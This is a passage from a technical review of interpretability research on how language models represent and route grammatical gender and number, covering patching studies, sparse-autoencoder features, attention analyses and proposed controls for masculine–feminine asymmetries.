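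In the early layers, swaps worked at the start of the sentence, in the middle layers at the words in between, and in the later layers at the final position. A direction learned in one language could also change the model's choice in another, and did so more reliably than directions learned for unrelated constructions. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar.

These sentences contain no tag question, so if gender information passes through "lied" or "because" on its way to the pronoun, its passage through "is" in GPT-2 small was probably not peculiar to "isn't". As usual with DAS, a successful swap at "lied" shows that later components can read gender there, but the model may normally rely on that position less than the swap suggests.

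The study doesn't establish anything about nouns like "robe", because its example "lui" follows from the fact that Mario is a man. For the other two constructions, the study tested whether a direction still worked when the model had to choose between new words. It didn't run this test for gender because no second set of gendered words was found that worked in all the languages. Within Italian, adjectives could serve as the second set. A model has to choose between "alta" and "alto" ("tall") after both "Maria è" ("Maria is") and "la torre è" ("the tower is"). If the direction that controls "lei" ("she") also controlled "alta" in both sentences, the gender of people and the gender of things would share at least part of their route.

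### Shared features for gender

Other studies look at the gender of nouns directly but don't record where in the sentence it is. For *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a list of thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as a plural noun.

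For each language and grammatical category, the researchers also trained a classifier to detect the category from the model's activations and identified the 32 features that influenced the classifier most. For some categories, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender. Removing every feature shared by at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of Llama's classifiers to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%.

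So Llama, which was trained mostly on English, seems to have a common representation of gender for languages that mark it. But if a classifier fails when a feature is removed, that shows only that the classifier used the feature. The language model might predict "bleue" in some other way. The classifiers also received the sum of the activations at all the tokens in a sentence, so a feature that helps them could come from "la", "robe", "bleue" or a later "elle". Brinkmann and colleagues also used features of this kind to change a model's translations, which is better evidence that the model uses them. This still doesn't show how gender information gets from a noun to an adjective.

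### German articles

Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, asked whether models choose German articles by rule. The article depends on the noun's gender and on its case, which reflects the noun's role in the sentence. Several combinations share a form:

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
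| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

The German article "der" is correct for both masculine subjects and feminine possessors. If a model works out the gender and case before choosing the article, researchers should be able to change how it handles one of these uses without affecting the other. If it has memorised associations between contexts and articles, changing one use might affect the others.

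To test this, the researchers hid the articles in Wikipedia sentences and computed gradients, which describe how the model's weights would have to change to make a particular wrong article more likely. They trained a small network to compress each gradient to a single number and expand that number into a change they could apply to the weights. They kept the changes small enough to preserve at least 99% of the model's performance on text without articles.

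One change was meant to affect only feminine nouns in the genitive, making German-BERT use "die" instead of the correct "der". It raised the probability of "die" there by 1.85 percentage points, but also by 1.40 points in the feminine dative and by 0.66 points for masculine nouns in the nominative, where "die" is never right. In text without articles, the rise was 0.18 points.

The changes also involved many of the same weights. For each pair of articles, such as "der" and "die", the researchers compared the 1,000 most important weights for different combinations of gender and case. The two most similar lists for each pair shared 75% to 90% of their weights, averaged over six models. In a control group whose combinations used different articles, the figure was 39%. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations.

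Overlap of this kind may not need memorisation, however. A model could first work out the gender and case correctly, and then a component in a late layer could write "der" for every combination that requires it. Any change that weakens this component would affect masculine subjects and feminine possessors alike. The training doesn't prevent this, because it teaches the small network to ignore other combinations when it reads a gradient but doesn't penalise side effects once the change is in the model's weights. The results are evidence against entirely separate machinery for each combination, but they don't show whether gender exists as a separate signal earlier in the model. Llama, the largest of the six models with 3.2 billion parameters, didn't show the clearest form of spillover, so the pattern may weaken in larger models.

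German articles are an awkward test of how gender information moves between positions because the article comes before the noun, and a decoder like GPT-2 can't carry gender back from a word it hasn't processed. When it generates "die", it in effect narrows down which nouns can follow. To test the two decoders among their six models, the researchers had to add a component that let predictions use words on both sides of the article. In an encoder such as BERT, gender can travel from the noun back to a masked article, but nobody seems to have tested that route with activation patching.

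### Attention patterns and older networks

Weaker evidence comes from *Lost in Translation?* (2026), which describes a model of gender in Occitan, a Romance language of southern France. The model has an attention layer that processes the sentence around a noun. Most of the attention went to the noun itself, and the next largest share typically went to its article. No head specialised in one kind of word. Hiding other words one at a time gave a similar ranking, with nouns having the largest average effect, followed by articles and other determiners, then adjectives. But the average effects were tiny, at 0.0026 for nouns and 0.0010 for determiners.

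In machine translation, the cue may be an English pronoun and the target a gendered word in another language. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) compares three translation models. OPUS-MT attended to gender cues with a single head in an early layer. mBART and NLLB-200 spread this attention more widely and got the gender right more often. Attention weights can't establish that any of these heads copied gender information. The cue also again indicates a person's gender.

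Most of the research on French predates today's models or uses small ones. Researchers have found that in LSTMs, the agreement of both adjectives and past participles with nouns depends on the same individual units. An LSTM has to keep the gender of "robe" in its running summary until it reaches the adjective, whereas a transformer can look back at "robe" at any time, so a unit that holds gender in an LSTM needn't have a counterpart in a transformer. The transformers in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models* chose the right gender for familiar nouns 82.5% or 90.2% of the time, depending on how they were trained. Newer tests such as *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a set of paired sentences in Quebec French, include agreement between adjectives and nouns. Their sentences could be used in patching experiments, but the tests alone measure only which sentence a model prefers.

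### How number reaches the verb

In "The executive that embarrassed the manager has", the verb is singular because "executive" is. If the noun were "executives", the verb would be "have". The task is much the same as in the French sentence, since the model has to find the subject, ignore the noun in between and carry one grammatical property to the end. Researchers have studied number agreement causally for several years. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) used the mediation analysis that Vig and colleagues had applied to gender bias.

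Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced how Google's Gemma 2B carries information about whether a subject is singular or plural in English and Spanish. They patched activations from a singular prompt into a plural one and vice versa. In the early layers, the activations at the subject noun determined which verb form the model predicted. The information then moved from the noun's position to the last position mainly through attention head 13.7, with help from head 17.4. Head 17.7 reduced the model's preference for the correct verb.

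Head 13.7 writes number along a single direction, and MLP neurons at the last position convert it into verb forms. The most important of these is neuron 2069 in layer 13. Its activation can be positive or negative, and the sign determines its effect:

- After a plural subject, the head's output pushes the neuron up, and the neuron promotes "are" and "were".
- After a singular subject, the head's output pushes it down, and the neuron promotes "is", "has" and "was".

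In Spanish, the same head and several of the same neurons matter. Adding the direction found with English sentences to the head's output on Spanish sentences made singular predictions plural, and subtracting it made plural predictions singular. In Gemma 2 2B, a newer model, a different head does this, and the English direction completely reversed only the predictions for plural Spanish subjects. Information about number therefore reaches the end of the sentence in a form that isn't tied to either language, at least in this family of models.

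The subject's number may travel indirectly. Patching also had an effect at "that" and "embarrassed" in the middle layers, so these words had received the subject's number. Head 13.7 attends broadly to the sentence and may collect number from the words in between, while head 17.4 concentrates on the subject and may take number from it directly. This is a guess, because Ferrando and Costa-jussà didn't patch the heads' values position by position.

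*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives some support to the idea of a relay. Its circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have" includes middle-layer neurons that respond to the number of the noun. These neurons are active at "secretaries" and also at "near", which has no number of its own, just as "is" has no gender in the sentence about Sarah. At "cars", the important neurons are in very late layers and concern the number of the verb. In the French sentence, "avec" is in the same position as "near", so it would be the first word to check for relayed gender information.

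### Do languages share the heads?

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 29 languages and five model families. Their prompts consist of "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense:" followed by a pronoun and the start of the verb form. They kept only verbs whose forms differ in the last token, so the model had to choose an ending. They then patched one attention head at a time and mapped how much each head mattered in each language.

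The maps were similar among the 24 languages in which the verb changes with the subject, but much less similar between these languages and the four in which it doesn't, such as Swedish. English marks only the third person singular ("she speaks"), and its map came closer to those of the languages with changing verbs only in those cases. What the heads have in common therefore seems to depend on whether a language requires the model to choose a verb ending.

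Gidi and colleagues also report that heads important in two languages distribute their attention in nearly the same way, with an average similarity of about 0.93. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because they divided attention into three shares, for the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else, and the last was by far the largest for all groups. By cosine similarity, a common way to compare such profiles, even the averages for conjugating and non-conjugating languages would score about 0.98. The pronoun's share is more informative, since it was 29% in conjugating languages and 18% in the others.

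The pronoun in these prompts comes right before the verb, and no second noun competes with it. The mechanism can change with the distance between subject and verb. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) reports a feature in the small model Pythia-70M that affects plural verbs only when other words separate them from the subject. Similarly, a gender circuit found in "la robe bleue" might not explain agreement in "la robe avec le sac est très bleue".

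Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that the model represents singular and plural asymmetrically. Removing the plural features from a plural noun made the model choose a singular verb, and adding them to a singular noun made it choose a plural one. The features for singular nouns had a weaker effect. The model apparently represents the singular mostly as the absence of a plural mark, and two larger models gave similar results. A gender experiment would therefore need to patch in both directions, because one of the two genders being compared might have no strong signal of its own.

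### Do gender and number use the same units?

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026) compared 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. They used BLiMP, a collection of pairs of English sentences, one correct and one with an error. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of units in the residual stream whose activation differed most between the correct and incorrect sentences. Two random selections would share about 1% of their units.

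Tests of agreement between determiners and nouns ("this" or "these") shared 69% of their units with one another on average. The figure was 40% for tests of agreement between subjects and verbs, and 23% for tests of agreement with words such as "herself" and "themselves". Each group shared only 8% to 10% of its units with tests of other kinds of grammar.

The lowest of the three agreement figures, 23%, is the most relevant to gender because it directly compares the two BLiMP tests in that group, one for gender ("himself" or "herself") and one for number. This overlap is far above chance but well below the overlap among tests that all concern number. The gender tested is still that of a person. BLiMP's tests of determiners and nouns don't cover gender agreement like that in "la robe", because English determiners agree only in number.

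A unit could also appear on several lists because it registers any mismatch, without carrying gender or number between tokens, since the researchers measured activations at the end of each sentence, after the error had occurred. Removing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, so the selected units do affect the models' judgements. But the drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma.

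Brinkmann and colleagues found that masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6% of their multilingual features, against an average of 13.9% for pairs of grammatical values. They attribute this to words that express both at once, such as the French "il". The overlap could also come from their sentences, since many masculine nouns are singular and a classifier for one property can therefore benefit from features of the other.

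### What number can and cannot tell us about gender

The way a model finds the right noun is the part most likely to carry over from number agreement to gender agreement. In "les robes avec le sac sont très bleues", the adjective is feminine and plural because "robes" is. An attention head that already attends to "robes" for its number could copy its gender in the same step, because a head copies a whole vector rather than a single labelled property. Elhage and colleagues saw heads that copied gender and plurality together. If so, the same query and key matrices would find the noun for both properties, and the head's output would have a separate direction for each.

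Gender and number are less likely to share the beginning of the route. English and French usually mark the plural on the noun itself, so a model can learn the difference between "executive" and "executives" as a pattern that holds for thousands of words. But the gender of the French noun "robe" has to come from what the model has learned about that word. Early MLPs at the noun may therefore matter more for gender than for number.

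Transfer from English is doubtful too. Gemma's Spanish circuit for number could build on an English one, since verbs in both languages agree with their subjects in number. But English adjectives don't agree with nouns in gender, so English text can't have taught a model to carry a noun's gender to an adjective. At most, it taught the model to carry a person's gender to a pronoun. Gidi and colleagues' result supports this doubt, because languages shared attention heads most clearly when they required the same kind of choice.

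The single dominant head for number in Gemma does not mean that gender also has one. Even for number, *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2* needed twelve heads for the simplest sentences.

French also tends to mark number on more words than gender. In "vos robes avec le sac sont très bleues", "vos" and "sont" both mark the subject as plural before the model reaches the adjective, but neither marks it as feminine. An attention head could take the plural from "sont", two words before the adjective, without attending to "robes". Such a head would look important in a patching study of number but might carry no gender information.

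## Do masculine and feminine words use different routes?

Solinsky and Pakhomov found that language models seem to represent the singular mostly as the absence of a plural mark, and models may likewise represent the masculine as the absence of a feminine mark. A model could move a strong feminine signal from "Sarah" to the target position and hardly any signal from "Dave", and still choose "he" after "Dave" because "he" is its default. Alternatively, the model could carry the two genders through different attention heads. Both would be asymmetries, but only the second would mean that the two genders use separate routes.

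### Where a difference can arise

Suppose that the same position in a prompt can hold a feminine word, a masculine word or a neutral one such as "person", and call the vectors there $x_f$, $x_m$ and $x_n$. If a head gives all three the same attention weight $A$, replacing the neutral word with a gendered one changes the head's output by

$$A\,(x_f - x_n)\,W_V W_O \quad\text{or}\quad A\,(x_m - x_n)\,W_V W_O$$

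The OV matrix is fixed and linear. If the two differences in brackets are exact opposites, the two changes are exact opposites as well, so the OV matrix can't by itself pass on the feminine and block the masculine. An asymmetry has to come from somewhere else:

- The words' own vectors may not be mirror images. If the gender coordinate is 0 at "person", +2 at "Sarah" and −0.3 at "Dave", a head with a weight of 0.5 and an OV scale of 1 writes +1 for Sarah and only −0.15 for Dave.
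- The head may attend to the words differently. With coordinates of +2 and −2 but weights of 0.6 and 0.2, it writes +1.2 and −0.4. In an extreme case, one head attends only to feminine words and another only to masculine ones.
- An MLP may respond to only one gender. A simple neuron that outputs its input when positive and 0 otherwise turns a signal of +2 into 2 and a signal of −2 into 0.

MLPs don't have to work like that, since the main number neuron in Gemma 2B handles both singular and plural subjects.

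Ahmad and colleagues found separate directions for "he" and "she" in GPT-2 small, but these aren't separate routes for masculine and feminine words, because each direction responds to both genders. The "his" direction in head 9.7 has an average activation of +0.12 after masculine prompts and −0.45 after feminine ones, so it also carries the information that Mary is a woman, by lowering the logit of "his". In the four pronoun directions that depended most on gender, the activation was further from zero after feminine prompts than after masculine ones. This doesn't show that the feminine signal is stronger, because a neutral prompt might not produce an activation of zero. If it produced −0.165 in head 9.7, midway between the two averages, the masculine and feminine signals would be equally strong.

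### The masculine default

The idea that models default to the masculine until they find feminine evidence goes back to Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*. They studied an LSTM trained on Wikipedia, so their results can't show what attention heads do. Their method splits each of the network's internal states into a part that comes from a chosen phrase and a part from everything else. It can also isolate the contribution of the network's intercepts, the constants it adds regardless of the input.

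The experiment used sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because", with 500 for each combination of genders, and compared the scores of "he" and "she" as the next word. The table shows how often "he" scored higher.

| Subject and object | Full model | Subject's part only | Subject's part, without the output intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, male | 100% | 100% | 93.2% |
| Male, female | 58.6% | 100% | 86.4% |
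| Female, male | 37.0% | 29.2% | 0.6% |
| Female, female | 1.2% | 77.2% | 0.8% |

In sentences about two women, the subject's part alone usually favours "he", but without the output intercepts it almost always favours "she". The output intercept is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she", so a feminine word has to favour "she" by more than 1.66 to outweigh the difference. "He" was nearly four times as frequent as "she" in the training text, and intercepts that reflected only those frequencies would differ by about 1.4 ($\ln 4$). Word frequency could therefore explain most of this difference.

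Frequency doesn't explain every default. In the same network, the singular was the default for verbs even though the plural verbs in the test occurred over five times as often in training. The network's internal intercepts favoured the singular, but its output intercepts favoured the plural.

Under the default hypothesis, the model's baseline favours "he", and masculine words add little to this baseline while feminine words add a lot. Only the claim about the words concerns how gender information moves, since a constant preference for "he" doesn't have to come from another token position.

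Jumelet and colleagues have good evidence for the baseline but weaker evidence that masculine words add little. In the table, a male subject favours "he" in most cases even without the output intercepts, so "father" may well contribute something. But the subject's contribution still includes some of the internal intercepts, which by themselves favour "he" more than 90% of the time. When the researchers also removed those intercepts in a test of grammatical number, singular subjects in simple sentences still led to singular verbs 69.7% of the time, and plural subjects always led to plural verbs. They report no such test for gender.

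They also found that feminine words had a stronger link to "she" than masculine words had to "he". But they measured each contribution as a share of the pronoun's total score, so the feminine link can look stronger just because "she" has a lower total. Suppose "he" has a total of 12 and "she" a total of 10, and each word adds 3 to the matching pronoun and 1 to the other. The masculine word's preference for "he" is then $3/12 - 1/10 = 0.15$, and the feminine word's preference for "she" is $3/10 - 1/12 \approx 0.22$, even though the two words contribute equally.

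### Evidence for a default in newer models

Several later results fit a masculine baseline. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) gave three language models English sentences about people in various jobs to translate into Italian. When the researchers replaced "he" and "she" with "they", the models used the masculine form of the job title in 75% to 86% of the translations where software could detect a gender. Italian speakers conventionally use the masculine for a person of unknown gender, so the result may reflect that convention as much as an assumption about the person.

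*The Unheard Alternative* (2025) studies a speech translation model. When the researchers hid the 5% of the sound that mattered most for the choice of gender, over 70% of the feminine translations became masculine, but only about 30% of the masculine ones became feminine. They suggest that the masculine may be a default that needs no particular cue, and note that the training speech has twice as many male speakers as female.

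A baseline preference for masculine forms would produce this pattern on its own. Suppose the feminine score minus the masculine score is −1 without any evidence, a female voice adds 3, and a male voice subtracts 3. The difference is then +2 for the female voice and −4 for the male voice. Hiding the evidence returns both to −1, so the feminine translation becomes masculine and the masculine one doesn't change, although the two voices supplied equally strong evidence. A slight general preference for masculine forms could also explain why the transformer in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models* was about 4 percentage points less accurate for feminine agreement than for masculine agreement in French.

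The default isn't always masculine. OLMo-2-7B chose "she" for most occupations when Trinley and colleagues prompted it without a story, and head 11.7 of GPT-2 small favours "her" regardless of the name.

### Are masculine and feminine vectors mirror images?

Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, looked for an asymmetry in the words' own vectors. They trained a BERT model from scratch on about 26 million words of Dutch books, then trained a linear classifier to tell masculine words from feminine ones by their last-layer vectors. The classifier was more than 92% accurate. A classifier that used only the most informative of the 768 dimensions was 77% accurate, and leaving that dimension out barely affected the full classifier, so the model has no single "gender unit".

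Klein and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on each dimension and compared recall for the two genders, meaning the share of each gender's examples that the classifier labeled correctly. Recall for masculine words was high in many dimensions, while recall for feminine words was often low and never exceeded 0.74. They conclude that the model spreads masculine information over many dimensions, concentrates feminine information in a few, and does not encode the two as opposite poles.

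Recall alone doesn't establish this. If a dimension contains no gender information and the training data include slightly more masculine examples, the classifier may label everything masculine. Its recall would then be 100% for masculine words and 0% for feminine ones, which could be mistaken for evidence that the dimension contains masculine information. The researchers used at most 200 occurrences of each word, but rare feminine words could still have had fewer, leaving the data unbalanced. A more direct test would be to measure how far the masculine and feminine vectors lie from those of neutral words.

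Their second experiment is more relevant to the movement of gender between positions. In Dutch sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"), they checked on which side of the classifier's gender direction the vector for the job fell. Many Dutch job titles have an unmarked form that applies to men and women and a separate feminine form, such as "verpleegster" for a female nurse. The published accuracies imply the following results for unmarked forms:

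| Job | Masculine side after a male subject | Masculine side after a female subject |
|---|---|---|
| Done mostly by men | 93% | 91% |
| Done mostly by women | 40% | 40% |

The subject's gender had almost no effect on the job title's vector. Klein and colleagues describe a persistent male default, but the vectors for jobs done mostly by women fell on the feminine side 60% of the time, even after "man". The stereotype of the job explains this better than a general male default does. In sentences about jobs done mostly by men, the vector fell on the feminine side 83% of the time when the job title had a feminine ending, compared with 9% for the unmarked form. The vector therefore reflected gender marked within the word far better than gender from elsewhere in the sentence.

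Counting only which side of zero a vector is on may hide movement. If "zij" moved the vector for "loodgieter" from +3 to +0.5, the vector would still count as masculine. As far as these results show, neither masculine nor feminine information reached the job title strongly, so there is little to compare. The model is also small, and the researchers didn't test whether its predictions depend on this direction.

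### Attention to "he" and "she" in translation

Two studies of translation compare attention to masculine and feminine pronouns. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* used pairs such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". The Italian translation has to choose between "la bibliotecaria" and "il bibliotecario". All three models tested have an encoder, so the position of "librarian" can receive information from the later pronoun. The researchers measured the attention weight from the job word to the pronoun in every encoder head. They treated weights well above 0.08 as notable, because a head that spread its attention evenly over a 13-word sentence would give each word about that much.

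In OPUS-MT and mBART, a few heads attended to "she" and "her", while attention to masculine pronouns was weaker and more spread out. In NLLB-200, some heads responded more to feminine pronouns and others more to masculine pronouns. Of the translation results, this is the closest to evidence of separate routes, but it is based on attention weights, which don't show what the heads copy.

Stereotypes complicate the comparison because the researchers analysed only pairs in which the model got both versions right, and most of those pairs concern jobs that women usually do. Such jobs made up 62% of the analysed pairs for mBART and 82% for OPUS-MT, which got only about 97 of the 1,584 pairs right. In most of these pairs, "she" matched the stereotype and "he" contradicted it, so an apparent difference between the pronouns could come from whether the pronoun was expected rather than from its gender.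 The researchers acknowledge this imbalance and recommend activation patching as a causal test.

In sentences about librarians and housekeepers, "he" received less attention than "she", at least in OPUS-MT and mBART. This is a problem for the popular explanation that models attend more to a pronoun when it contradicts the expected gender, because both jobs are stereotypically female. A general masculine default might already have favoured "il bibliotecario", but it would have to outweigh the stereotype of the job.

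Manna and colleagues extended the work to three decoders of 7 billion parameters each. TowerBase is Llama2 with further training on text that includes translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained to follow translation instructions. This time they measured attention from the Italian job title, as the model produced it, back to the English pronoun. They report that attention to masculine pronouns was generally weaker, but describe this as the result of a preliminary inspection. They publish the detailed weights only for feminine pronouns, so readers can't judge from the paper how large the difference was.

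The weights for feminine pronouns show that attention can be a poor predictor of behaviour. The table gives the weights of two prominent heads in layer 15, the share of pairs each model translated correctly with both pronouns, and the share of masculine forms when the English sentence used "they".

| Model | Head 15.10 | Head 15.25 | Both versions correct | Masculine after "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
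| Llama2 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 0.17 | 0.16 | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 0.19 | 0.16 | 36.7% | 75.2% |

From Llama2 to TowerBase, attention to the pronoun rose by a third in one head and by half in the other, but the model didn't use the pronoun any better. From TowerBase to TowerInstruct, attention hardly changed, but the share of correct pairs tripled. Manna and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning taught the model to use a signal it already had. If so, the important change was in the heads' outputs or in how later components used them, and attention weights don't measure either.

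The two heads do at least seem to attend to the pronoun mainly when the models translate the person it refers to. When the models translated the other person in the sentence, the attention weight on the pronoun in these heads was never above 0.04.

### "Man" and "woman" in Gemma

*Micro-experiment*, an informal forum post, goes beyond attention weights by building attribution graphs for Google's Gemma-2-2B on the prompts "John was a young" and "Mary was a young". An attribution graph replaces the model's MLPs with learned features, many of which a person can interpret, and estimates how much each feature contributes to an output.

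Among all features that raised the output by at least 1.0, those related to gender supplied 73.8% of the activation for "woman" but only 28.8% for "man". In absolute terms, gender features contributed 2.4 times as much to "woman" as to "man". These figures imply that the two words received about the same total support, but that most of the support for "man" came from features unrelated to gender, such as those for "young" and for people in general.

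Steering was also asymmetric. Steering the female-related features by a factor of −0.1 changed "woman" to "man", but steering the male-related features by −0.5 or −1.0 did not produce a feminine noun.

Unlike the speech translation results, the difference in contributions suggests that masculine words actually add less, rather than only that the baseline is masculine. But it comes from one pair of prompts with one pair of names, and "young man" is such a common phrase that "young" could make "man" more likely by itself. A prompt such as "The person was a young" would show how much. The author was also unsure whether the percentage was the best measure. Steering can take a model outside its normal range, and increasing the male features once made Gemma describe John as a young, energetic cat.

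The steering result is the less informative of the two because a model with a masculine baseline would still predict "man" after the masculine evidence was removed, however strong that evidence had been.

The author briefly tried other languages and found mostly masculine continuations in German and French, but more feminine than masculine ones in Spanish. The author called this comparison "at best suggestive". A reader later pointed out in a reply that the German prompt, which ended in "ein junger" ("a young"), was already masculine in form, and the author then suspected a similar problem with the Spanish prompt.

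### Why swapping the two genders hides an asymmetry

Path patching could determine whether the two genders use the same heads, but published comparisons of masculine and feminine cues are hard to find. In the clearest example, a study of search models, Chen and colleagues found largely the same late heads for male and female documents, but they averaged the two directions of patching together.

Research on grammatical number offers a better design. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) separates prompts that call for a plural pronoun from those that call for a singular one, and examines the attention of the pronoun-selecting heads in each set. A gender study could do the same with masculine and feminine prompts. The paper also reports patching experiments on GPT-2 and two sizes of Qwen3, which helps show whether a pattern is peculiar to one network.

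However, separate prompts aren't enough if the only corrupted prompt has the opposite gender. Suppose a model's logit for "she" minus its logit for "he" is −1 after a neutral noun, and that a feminine noun adds 3 to this difference while a masculine noun subtracts 0.5. The table compares this one-sided model with a balanced one, in which feminine and masculine nouns have equally strong effects.

| | One-sided model | Balanced model |
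|---|---|---|
| After a neutral noun | −1 | +0.25 |
| After a feminine noun | +2 | +2 |
| After a masculine noun | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Change from swapping the genders, either way | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Change from neutral to feminine | 3 | 1.75 |
| Change from neutral to masculine | 0.5 | 1.75 |

Swapping the masculine and feminine nouns changes the output by 3.5 in either direction in both models. In the one-sided model, the feminine noun has six times the effect of the masculine one, but this difference appears only when each is compared with a neutral noun.

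The same thing can happen to a single head. Suppose head A adds 2.5 after a feminine noun and nothing after a masculine or neutral one, while head B adds 0.5 after a feminine noun and subtracts 0.5 after a masculine one. Together they produce the +3 and −0.5 of the one-sided model. Patching head A's masculine output into the feminine prompt lowers the score by 2.5, and patching its feminine output into the masculine prompt raises it by 2.5. Head A therefore looks like the most important head for both genders, although it does nothing for masculine nouns. This is why finding that the same heads matter in both directions is only weak evidence of a shared route. If the patches came from a neutral prompt instead, head A would have an effect of 2.5 for the feminine and 0 for the masculine.

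Researchers sometimes replace an activation with its average over many prompts instead. This has the same defect if half of those prompts are masculine and half feminine. In the one-sided model, the average score is +0.25, which is 1.75 away from each gender's score, so the two effects must be equal.

### Finding a neutral prompt

A neutral prompt raises the same problem as in the study of the GPT-2 pronoun circuit, where using "That person" removed the name as well as the gender. For nouns, "the person" or "the neighbour" can replace "the sister" and "the brother", and for names, a researcher could use ones shared by men and women. No single word is reliably neutral, since a model may associate even "neighbour" with men. Testing several neutral words would show how much the answer depends on the word chosen.

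The choice of corrupted input can change which heads a search finds. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports patching the heads of GPT-2 small on the task about the years of a war, with 300 prompts corrupted either by replacing a token or by adding random noise. The two methods gave lists of heads that had little in common apart from 7.10 and 9.1. A neutral noun and a noun of the opposite gender are more alike than a real word and noise, but a researcher who uses only one of these nouns can't assume that the other would lead to the same heads.

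A neutral noun is even harder to find for grammatical gender, because every French noun has a gender. "Enfant" ("child") can refer to a boy or a girl, and "l'enfant" doesn't reveal which, so it works as a neutral noun for people. There is no similar noun for "robe" ("dress") and "manteau" ("coat"). An invented noun after "votre" might work, as long as its ending doesn't suggest a gender the way "-ette" suggests the feminine.

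### Other controls

Researchers need to match masculine and feminine words for frequency because a model is trained on more examples of common words. If "Dave" is rarer in the training text than "Sarah", its vector may carry a weaker gender signal for that reason alone. Researchers can choose names of similar frequency, but they can't always match pairs like "actor" and "actress". For those, they can check whether the difference between the genders persists after controlling for frequency statistically. The frequency of the predicted words also matters. If "he" appears four times as often as "she" in the training text, the model may favor "he" regardless of the prompt, and the neutral prompt measures that preference.

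Tokenisation alone can create an asymmetry between masculine and feminine words. Feminine nouns often consist of a masculine or unmarked form plus an ending. If a tokeniser splits off the ending, the feminine information first appears at an extra position that the masculine word doesn't have, and a head that reads this position will look like a head for feminine words. Splitting a target such as "bleue" causes the same problem, so the masculine and feminine versions of each cue and target should have the same number of tokens.

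A comparison must also balance stereotypes, so that "she" contradicts the expected gender as often as "he" does. It needs swaps within a gender, such as "Sarah" for "Mary" in English or "robe" for "jupe" in French.

With those controls in place, researchers could patch a head's values and keys separately to see whether an asymmetry comes from the words' vectors or from attention. They could also test for an MLP that responds to only one gender by taking a neutral prompt, adding a gender direction to the MLP's input in one run, subtracting the same amount in another, and comparing the outputs.

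Researchers should directly estimate the difference between each head's feminine and masculine effects, with a margin of error. Comparing separate lists of important heads for each gender can mislead, because with a cut-off of 0.05, a head with effects of 0.051 and 0.049 would appear on only one list.
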